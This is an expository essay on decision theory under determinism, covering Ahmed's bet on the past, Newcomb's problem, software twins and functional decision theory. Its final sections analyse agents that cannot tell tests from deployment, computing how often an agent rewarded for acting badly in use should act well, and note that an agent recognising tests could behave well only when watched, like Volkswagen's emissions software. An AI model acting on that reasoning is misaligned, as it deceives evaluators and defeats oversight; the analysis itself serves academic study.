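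Lewis's account can make the worse bet seem better when someone bets on the laws themselves. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) describes a person who is certain that no miracle ever happens. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one, while bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. This person is sure to get $10 from *a* and only $1 from *b*. But on Lewis's account, someone who takes *a* should think that taking *b* would have required a miracle and paid $11, and someone who takes *b* should think that taking *a* would have required a miracle and paid nothing. Bet *b* therefore seems better in either case. Ahmed argues that Suzie's Bet 1 is also a bet against the laws, because among the situations she should consider on Lewis's account, it pays $10 only in those with a miracle.

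On Cian Dorr's view, if Suzie had raised her hand, the laws would have been the same and the world would have been different all the way back, though perhaps only in microscopic details. P would then have been false, so a decision theory based on these counterfactuals favours Bet 2.

But a similar bet is also a problem for this account. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, keeps the payoffs but changes the proposition to one that is true if the world's actual state at noon yesterday, together with whatever laws hold, determines that she lowers her hand. On Dorr's account, the laws would have been the same whatever she did, so whether the proposition is true doesn't depend on her act. Bet 1 is again better by $9 in both columns, and she again loses $1 if she takes it.

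On Gallow's view, if Suzie had acted differently, the initial conditions would have been the same and no law would have been broken. Together, these two facts entail that she acts as she actually does, so Gallow has to reject the standard principle that if two things would have been true, whatever they jointly entail would also have been true. The alternative is to say that nothing would have been different, which would make comparing choices pointless.

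Rejecting the principle makes it harder to say what an act is worth, because a decision rule normally assigns a value to a complete outcome. Schwarz raises this problem for a related proposal based on Pearl's interventions. Williamson and Sandgren suggest another approach in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, which adds impossible worlds to the standard account.

### Decision rules for a determined agent

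Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep Lewis's counterfactuals but argue that some are irrelevant to decisions. In one example, Simone is 99% confident of a proposition H about the past. A bet on H wins her a car if H is true and loses her $10 if it is false. But she knows that H and the laws of nature together determine that she won't bet. "If H is true, I would win a car by betting" is true on Lewis's account, but she could win only if a law were broken, so that counterfactual gives her no reason to bet.

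Their rule, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps:

1. Exclude every combination of an act and a state of the world that would require breaking a law.
2. For each act, rescale the credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Use these credences to calculate the act's causal expected value.

This rules out P for Bet 1, which is then certain to lose $1, and rules out not-P for Bet 2, which is then certain to gain $1.

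The right choice is less clear without certainty. Suppose Suzie is only 99% confident that P determines that she takes Bet 2, and equally confident that not-P determines that she takes Bet 1. If the first step requires certainty, she excludes nothing and should take Bet 1. If it requires only high confidence, she should take Bet 2, but any exact threshold looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave this open.

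Kment instead evaluates each act by assuming it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. If Suzie is certain of determinism, taking Bet 1 is compatible with those facts only if P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. Taking Bet 2 is compatible with them only if P is true, so Bet 2 is worth $1.

Kment's rule agrees with evidential decision theory when the agent is sure that the unaffected facts determine the act, and with causal decision theory when the agent is sure that they do not. Otherwise it gives a weighted average. For example, suppose Suzie gives 45% credence to the past and laws determining Bet 2, 45% to their determining Bet 1, and 10% to their leaving the choice open. P is false in the last two cases, so Bet 1 is still worth −$1. Bet 2 is compatible with the first and last cases, so its value is

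(0.45 × 1 + 0.10 × (−10)) / 0.55 = −1.

The two bets are therefore equally good. She should take Bet 2 if she were less confident that the choice was open, and Bet 1 if she were more confident, with the remaining probability still split evenly. Evidential decision theory would still favour Bet 2 at 10% confidence. If she is equally likely to take either bet when the choice is open, Bet 2 is worth −$0.10 on that theory, compared with −$1 for Bet 1.

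The rule can also recommend betting against a theory one believes. In one of Kment's examples, a person who wants only to speak truly must assert or deny a deterministic theory L. The person's credences are as follows:

- 60% that L is true and determines that they deny it;
- 10% that L is true and determines that they assert it;
- 30% that L is false and the laws leave the choice open.

Asserting L is compatible only with the second and third possibilities, where the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. Denying L is compatible only with the first and third, where the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or about 33%. By Kment's rule, the person should therefore deny L, even though they think it is 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it is a substantial drawback for a rule meant to avoid bad bets on the laws.

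McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, keeps the idea that causal consequences matter, but argues that the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context. Suppose Fred stands on a roof with no net below. Depending on the context, we can reasonably say that if he had jumped, he would have died, or that he would have lived, because he would have jumped only if there had been a net.

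McNamara's theory also favours Bet 2. Counterfactuals give this result only if P is false in the imagined situation where Suzie raises her hand, so the past has to vary in this context, though it can stay fixed in ordinary decisions.

Others deny that Suzie faces a real decision. James Joyce argues that if each state of the world allows only one act, the agent could not have done better. Sandgren and Williamson reply with another choice between two acts. The first act loses $100 in state Q and wins $200 in state R, and either state determines that the agent performs it. The second act wins $100 in state P and pays nothing in the other states, and P determines that the agent performs it. Barbara is almost certain of Q, and Ian is almost certain of R. It seems Barbara should choose the second act and Ian the first, but if neither faced a decision, there would be no advice to give them.

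Ahmed also shows that the problem doesn't require determinism. Let Q now be a fact about the past that the agent can't affect. The first act wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while the second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. The first is better by $2 whether or not Q is true. But suppose the laws make Q 20% likely given the first act and 80% likely given the second. On average, the first act then loses 20 cents and the second wins 20 cents.

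### One set of credences for two problems

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows that a better account of counterfactuals can't satisfy every causal intuition about these cases. The proof covers any theory that values an act by its expected outcome on the supposition that the agent performs it. The supposition can change the agent's credences in any way that makes the act certain.

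Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is probably true. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises a hand now. The agent starts with the same credences in two problems:

- **Betting on the laws:** Raising the hand endorses D, and keeping it down denies D. The agent cares only about speaking truly, so it seems that they should raise it.
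- **Newcomb on the past:** The agent gains M if H is true and a smaller extra amount T for keeping the hand down. This matches Newcomb's problem, where taking a second box adds a fixed sum to whatever a predictor has already put in the first. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, so they should keep the hand down here.

Write R for a probability on the supposition that the agent raises the hand, and K for one on the supposition that they keep it down. Then

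R(D) ≤ R(H) ≤ K(H) ≤ K(not D).

The first inequality holds because if the agent raises the hand and D is true, the state in 1900 must have determined this, so H is true. The second follows from Newcomb on the past. Keeping the hand down has to be better however small T is compared with M, and this is possible only if supposing that the agent does so makes H no less likely. The third holds because if H is true and the agent keeps the hand down, D must be false.

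But raising the hand is better in the bet on the laws only if R(D) is greater than K(not D), so no theory of this type can give both answers.

Evidential decision theorists and followers of Dorr can reject the causal answer to Newcomb on the past. Sandgren and Williamson's rule and Kment's rule also give a different answer in this special case, but they keep the causal answer in many other cases. McNamara allows different suppositions in different contexts. Elga thinks this approach is worth exploring, but asks how the context would determine the supposition, especially in a decision that combines both problems. Elga finds all the assumptions appealing and doesn't choose which to give up.

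In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes causal decision theory. An agent can start both problems with the same credences but revise them differently while deliberating.

Fusco gives the example of a choice between staying in Hoboken and taking a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if they predicted you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if they predicted you would go. If you are 75% confident that they predicted you would stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But as you travel to Secaucus, you become more confident that they predicted you would go and left the $15 there. By the time you arrive, going looks better.

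Fusco therefore asks which acts still look at least as good as the alternatives once the agent is nearly certain to perform them. In the bet on the laws, an agent who becomes confident that they will raise their hand also becomes confident that D determined this, so endorsing D remains attractive. In Newcomb on the past, keeping the hand down is better at every credence. So the agent can give both answers, but uses different credences by the time they act.

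If the agent faces both problems at once, Fusco adds the payoffs. If a correct bet on the laws is worth more than T, keeping the hand down is then no longer the better choice in every case. This is a reasonable answer to the combined problem, though it requires the agent's beliefs about what they will do and what the past was like to depend on the prizes on offer.

But the reply doesn't help Suzie. She gets $11 more if P is true, whichever bet she takes, and $9 more from Bet 1 than from Bet 2, whether or not P is true. Her problem therefore has the same structure as Newcomb on the past, with the roles of the two hand movements reversed. Changing her credence in P doesn't remove the $9 difference. On Fusco's approach, she should take Bet 1 and lose $1, believing that Bet 2 would have lost her $10.

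### What it means to depend on an act

These arguments involve three different claims about how the past relates to Suzie's choice: that the choice causes P to be true or false, that P would have been different if she had chosen differently, and that her choice is evidence about P.

Ahmed argues that the agency theory of causation described in the first section implies the first claim, because the correlation between Suzie's act and P remains even if she controls the act freely. Causal decision theory would then favour Bet 2. Ahmed rejects this version of causation because it would mean that every human act affects all the past events that determined it.

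Dorr accepts that the past depends counterfactually on the act, but this dependence does not require the act to cause the past. Some philosophers appeal to the low-entropy past to support a similar view. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, objects that this dependence seems a poor reason to act. If P would be true but not because of Suzie's choice, she has done nothing to bring about the good result.

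All sides accept that the act is evidence about P. They disagree about whether this evidence should affect the choice.

| | Act causes P | P depends counterfactually on act | Act is evidence about P | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory with Lewis's miracles | No | No | Yes | Bet 1 |
| Agency theory, as Ahmed interprets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bet 2 |
| Dorr's counterfactuals | No | Yes | Yes | Bet 2 |
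| Evidential decision theory | No | Not needed | Yes | Bet 2 |
| Sandgren and Williamson | No | No | Yes | Bet 2 |
| Kment | No | No | Yes | Bet 2 |

The first version of P blurs these distinctions. If P means that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, then P entails that she takes Bet 2, and she can make P false by taking Bet 1. Schwarz argues that causal decision theory would therefore favour Bet 2 as well. The same applies if Billy decides who has won by watching which hand movement she makes, because her payoff then depends on an act she controls.

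Schwarz also warns that the word "actual" can cause confusion. Let Q be the proposition that everything is as it actually is. Betting on Q seems certain to win. But if you had bet against Q instead, things would have been different from how they actually are, so it can seem that you would have won. To avoid this, we need to state exactly which possible situations count as wins.

For a fair test of causal decision theory, P should therefore concern only the physical state of the world in the distant past, and Billy should settle the bet using an independent record of that state. Schwarz has no strong intuition about this version but leans towards the act that causal decision theory recommends. Ahmed reports that everyone who heard the case, in philosophy seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. Some of them may have been thinking of a version in which Suzie controls whether she wins.

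### Editing the choice of a running program

A running program offers another comparison, though it does not come from the cited work. The program's rule corresponds to the laws, and its starting state corresponds to the past. P is true if the rule, applied to that state, leads the program to take Bet 2.

Just before the program bets, an experimenter can overwrite the choice in its memory, much as in activation patching. This edit is a real counterpart of Lewis's small miracle, because it breaks the program's rule at only one step and leaves everything earlier unchanged. Unlike the miracle, it breaks no law of physics.

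| | Run left alone | Experimenter overwrites the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rule leads to Bet 1, so P is false | Bet 1, −$1 | Bet 2, −$10 |
| Rule leads to Bet 2, so P is true | Bet 2, +$1 | Bet 1, +$10 |

The experimenter can produce all four results in Ahmed's table, but the program's deliberation can produce only the two in the middle column. That deliberation consists of applying the rule to the starting state, so P is false if the deliberation leads to Bet 1.

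The statement "Bet 1 would have paid $10" can therefore correctly describe what an edit would do without giving the program a good reason to choose Bet 1. Even if the experimenter sometimes overwrites the choice, a program whose rule leads to Bet 2 wins $1 or $10, while one whose rule leads to Bet 1 loses $1 or $10.

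## One program run twice

A developer tests a trained model on an input and records the output. A month later, the deployed model receives the same input. If the weights, random seed and rounding are also the same, the later output matches the earlier one. Anyone who knows the later output therefore knows the test output, so the later output can seem to determine the earlier one.

A tiny program multiplies its input by a stored weight w. With w = 3 and an input of 4, it outputs 12 in both runs.

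| | Test output | Later output | 3 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Overwrite the later output with 20 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Change w to 5 between the runs | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Change w to 5 before both runs | 20 | 20 | 12 |

Overwriting the later output does not change the test output. The weight is a common cause of both outputs, so changing it before both runs changes both. It is still true that if the later output had been 20, the test output would have been 20 too, but this is a backtracking counterfactual.

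The last column never changes. After the edit, the computer calculates 5 × 4, but 3 × 4 is still 12. What a particular program outputs on a particular input is a mathematical fact, and no physical edit can change it. An engineer can only change which program the computer runs or interfere with the run.

"Changing the output" can therefore mean changing the output of one run, the weights both runs use, or the mathematical function the program computes. Decision theorists disagree about which of these an agent should imagine changing when it chooses.

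### Software twins

Suppose a deterministic AI system cares only about its own money. The authorities copy it, put the two copies in distant rooms and give them identical inputs. Each copy can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish. The table shows what one copy receives.

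| | Twin sends | Twin takes |
|---|---|---|
| Send $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory recommends taking the $1,000, which pays $1,000 more in either column. If a copy is 99% confident that its twin will take the money, it values taking at $11,000 and sending at $10,000. But the copies run the same program on the same input, so they always do the same thing, and each receives $1,000,000 if they send or $1,000 if they take.

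Some conclude that each copy can "control" what the other does without causing it. A copy can make words appear on the whiteboard in its twin's room by writing them on its own whiteboard, even if no signal could travel between the rooms in time. The claim extends to the past. Suppose the authorities make the copies on Monday, and the copies choose on Friday whether to send the money. By sending it, a copy makes it true that Monday's state, run forward, leads to sending. Anyone could check this later by running an untouched copy of Monday's state.

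According to a later clarification, this is not a claim about physics. Nobody can causally influence or change the past. The disagreement is about whether the probabilities of past events should vary with the act when an agent compares its options, and Ahmed's bet raises the same question for a single agent. One reply is that causal decision theory, like Newtonian physics, has a limited range and fails only where something can predict the agent. Such cases may be rare, since someone has to build the twins on purpose.

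On the interventionist account, neither copy affects the other, because if a technician moves one copy's hand, the other copy's hand stays still. A copy's own choice, however, is not a clean intervention. The program that produces it also affects the other copy's choice by a separate route, which violates condition M3 from the first section. As with Ahmed's bet, only an outside edit could produce the two results in which the copies act differently.

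### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor takes the place of the twin. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the chooser decides.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sets out the standard calculation. If the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice the person makes, evidential decision theory gives these values:

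One box: 1,000,000R,

Both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R).

Evidential decision theory favors taking only the opaque box if the predictor's accuracy, R, is greater than 0.5005. At 90% accuracy, taking only that box has an expected value of $900,000, compared with $101,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory uses the same probability that the opaque box is full for either act, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

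A predictor could beat 50.05% without extraordinary powers. Neal imagines one who sorts people into categories, perhaps by religion or bowling score, and predicts that each person will do what most people in the same category have done before. Neal argues that people should take both boxes in that case, because the choice and the prediction are correlated only through common causes.

Neal supports this with an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Participants know that the share who take one box is either 80% or 20%, and consider the two equally likely. A participant who feels typical and takes one box should then be 80% confident that it is full:

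(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one.

This is a good reply to the argument that taking one box must be rational because the people who do it end up richer, but it does not apply to the software twins. Unlike a participant, who can depart from the majority, a twin can't choose differently from its copy, and twins that send the money always end up richer than twins that take it.

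### A chooser who may be the simulation

Neal argues that predicting people almost perfectly would require simulating their thoughts in detail. The predictor would run the simulation, see what the simulated person chose and fill the boxes accordingly. This is again one program run twice, and the simulation is the test run. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On that view, the simulated person is conscious and can't tell that they are not the real one.

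Someone looking at the boxes should therefore consider it equally likely that they are the real chooser or the simulated one. The effect of taking one box instead of both depends on which they are:

- If they are real, they lose $1,000.
- If they are simulated, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box, so the real chooser gains $1,000,000.

The average effect is

½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500.

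Causal decision theory now recommends taking one box, which is better by $499,500 at even odds. This doesn't require any influence on the past, because the simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the boxes and affects them in the ordinary way. The real choice comes afterwards and doesn't affect them. With these payoffs, taking one box is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001.

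The calculation requires the simulated chooser to care about the real one. A simulated chooser who cared only about themselves would gain nothing either way, so a selfish person should decide as if they were real, and causal decision theory would again recommend both boxes. Neal considers such selfishness bizarre in someone who has almost the same thoughts as the real chooser and may be that person. But the software twins are selfish by stipulation, and being unsure which twin it is gives a copy no reason to send the money, because sending it costs either twin $1,000. Neal's argument therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement about the twins.

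According to Neal, quantum physics rules out a perfect simulation of a person, and nobody knows whether an imperfect one would be good enough. An AI system on a digital computer is much easier to predict, because someone can copy its exact state and run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster machine. Neal doesn't conclude that such a system should take one box. One difficulty is that the even odds above assume two identical runs amount to two conscious beings, when they might amount to only one.

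### Intervening on a function

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that agents treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output of that function would have the best results. In the language of interventions, let F be the function's output on the twins' shared input, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be what the twins do:

Y₁ = F, Y₂ = F.

Causal decision theory evaluates do(Y₂ = send), which leaves Y₁ unchanged. Functional decision theory evaluates do(F = send), which changes both Y₁ and Y₂, so it recommends sending the money. It also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor's forecast depends on the same function. Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the copies agree for logical rather than causal reasons.

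This differs from following the evidence. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* describes a brain lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, evidential decision theory advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Functional decision theory permits it because people have the lesion from birth, whatever their decision function outputs.

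Some of the theory's other recommendations are harder to accept. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the chooser sees the $1,000,000, evidential and causal decision theory recommend taking the $1,000 as well. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, because if the function's output were "take both", the predictor would probably have left the $1,000,000 box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this result.

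A more basic problem is what do(F = send) means if F is in fact "take". Pearl's surgery needs equations that stand for separate mechanisms, and arithmetic has no separate mechanisms. If 3 × 4 were 20, it is unclear whether 4 × 3 would also be 20, or whether 3 × 5 would be 23. Statements about what would follow from an impossibility are called counterpossibles. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, all counterpossibles are true, so they can't favour one choice over another. A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that a full version of the theory needs a better account, along with a notion of similarity.

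Kocurek argues that most people can avoid the problem. "If my decision procedure had output something else" can mean that I would have had a different procedure, which is possible. In the first table, this means changing w to 5 before both runs. This reading gives the same advice in Newcomb's problem. It suits people, who rarely know exactly how they decide, but not an agent that is certain it would be running the same program whatever the program's output. An AI system that can read its own code might be in that position, and the theory's developers had such systems in mind.

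Changing the program also requires choosing a replacement. Both 5x and 3x + 8 give 20 when x is 4, but when x is 5 they give 25 and 23. The choice between them doesn't matter if both runs receive the same input, but it can matter if the predictor tested the program on a slightly different input.

For agents that do need counterpossibles, Kocurek lists several approaches, such as adding impossible worlds to the standard theory or adding mathematical facts to causal models as extra variables. One objection, which Kocurek takes from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that supposing an impossibility could give both a statement and its negation a probability of 1, although their probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's word "not" can change meaning under the supposition, while the theorist's "not" keeps its usual meaning.

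That makes the calculation consistent, but the agent still has to know which counterpossibles to believe. Experiments can reveal causal structure, but no comparable method can show what would follow if 3 × 4 were 20. Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable but leaves open which solution is best. Philosophers are still proposing new solutions, such as the one in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

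Some recent work intervenes on an agent's rule for choosing, which avoids assuming impossible arithmetic. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026) treat Newcomb's problem as an environment that responds to the agent's rule as well as its act. Their agent maximises its worst-case expected reward and finds the best strategy, though they have built it only for simple problems in which nothing carries over from one choice to the next. Sjölander (*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, 2026) judges a decision theory by what would happen if an intervention, such as education, imposed it on a whole population.

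Causal decision theorists can agree that it would be good to become a one-boxer before the predictor makes the forecast, and still hold that someone who already faces the boxes should take both. Intervening on the rule can show which agent to build or become, but it takes a further argument to show that an existing agent should choose in the same way.

### Tests that look like real use

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can't remember whether they have been in the same situation before. In the paper's simulation problems, a developer may test an agent before deploying it, and the agent can't distinguish the tests from real use.

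In the simplest example, the agent receives 10 for acting badly in use and 1 for acting well. The developer tests it with probability 4/5 and, if it passes, tests it again with probability 4/5. If the agent acts badly in either test, the developer doesn't deploy it and it receives 0. Let g be the probability that the agent acts well, with a separate random draw in each run. Its expected payoff is

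U(g) = (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The first bracket is the probability that the agent reaches deployment after no tests, one test or two. Always acting badly is worth 2 and always acting well is worth 1. Because of the tests, the best rule is to act well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43. If the developer always ran n tests, the best g would be 10n/(9n + 9), so nine tests would be enough to make always acting well the best rule.

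This example also shows that changing one output can have a different effect from changing the rule behind all of them. Suppose an agent whose rule is to always act badly acts well in just one run. If that run is a test, the agent may pass, avoid a second test and then act badly in use, which adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 to its expected payoff. If the run is real use, the agent gives up 9, which subtracts 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Changing one output therefore lowers the expected payoff by 0.2, although changing the rule to g = 0.55 would raise it by 0.43.

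Tewolde and colleagues call a rule a causal decision theory equilibrium if no single departure of this kind would improve it. The best rule is always an equilibrium, but worse rules can be too, such as always acting badly in this example.

They looked for equilibria because finding the best rule is computationally very hard in large problems. They compared algorithms on 61 problems, some about simulation, some about privacy and some generated at random. Regret matching, a family of methods that favour actions which would have done better so far, usually converged faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. One version matched the best value that any method found in 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44.3% for gradient descent. On the simulation problems, that version and gradient descent reached the same values, which were optimal wherever a commercial solver could finish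 and check them.

These results cover how to compute good rules but don't show that real AI systems follow them. The developer fixes the testing strategy in advance, so it can't adapt to the agent. The methods also need the whole problem written out as a tree of possible events, which is impossible for open-ended use.

### When the two runs come apart

All these arguments depend on the correlation between the runs, and separate random seeds weaken it. If a program acts well with probability g in each run, its outputs match with probability g² + (1 − g)², which is 82% when g is 0.9 and 50% when g is 0.5. The weights are still a common cause of both outputs, so a good test result is evidence about g, and therefore about the later output, unless the developer already knows g.

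Separate seeds also change which rules are available. In Tewolde and colleagues' example, a program with the same seed in every run either always acts well or always acts badly, so its expected payoff can't exceed 2. With separate draws, it can reach 2.43. Neal finds a much smaller effect in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. If every run takes one box with probability 0.99983, the real chooser can expect $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box. Neal uses this to argue against treating the real and simulated choosers as one person who must always make the same choice.

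Different inputs can also weaken the correlation, depending on what the program does with them. Twins in different-coloured hats will still choose alike if the program ignores hats. A light that signals to one twin that the other has already chosen is more likely to weaken it, because some decision rules take that into account.

Even a weak correlation can decide the choice under evidential decision theory when the stakes are unequal. Neal describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who face the same payoffs as the software twins but are only similar people. Suppose Alice starts with even odds on what Sue will do. Under evidential decision theory, she should send the money if her own choice would shift that probability by more than 0.05 percentage points in either direction. Her choice will shift it by that much until she has evidence equivalent to about 1,000 earlier cases, split evenly. Neal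 recommends taking the $1,000, since nothing Alice does affects Sue.

The correlation can disappear if the system can tell the runs apart. In 2015, regulators found that some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them. The same program ran in the laboratory and on the road, but its inputs showed which setting it was in. An agent in the simulation example that could recognise the tests would act well in them and badly in use, and would receive 10 every time. Similarly, a simulated chooser who saw a sign saying "simulation" could take one box, and the real chooser, seeing no sign, could take both and leave with $1,001,000.
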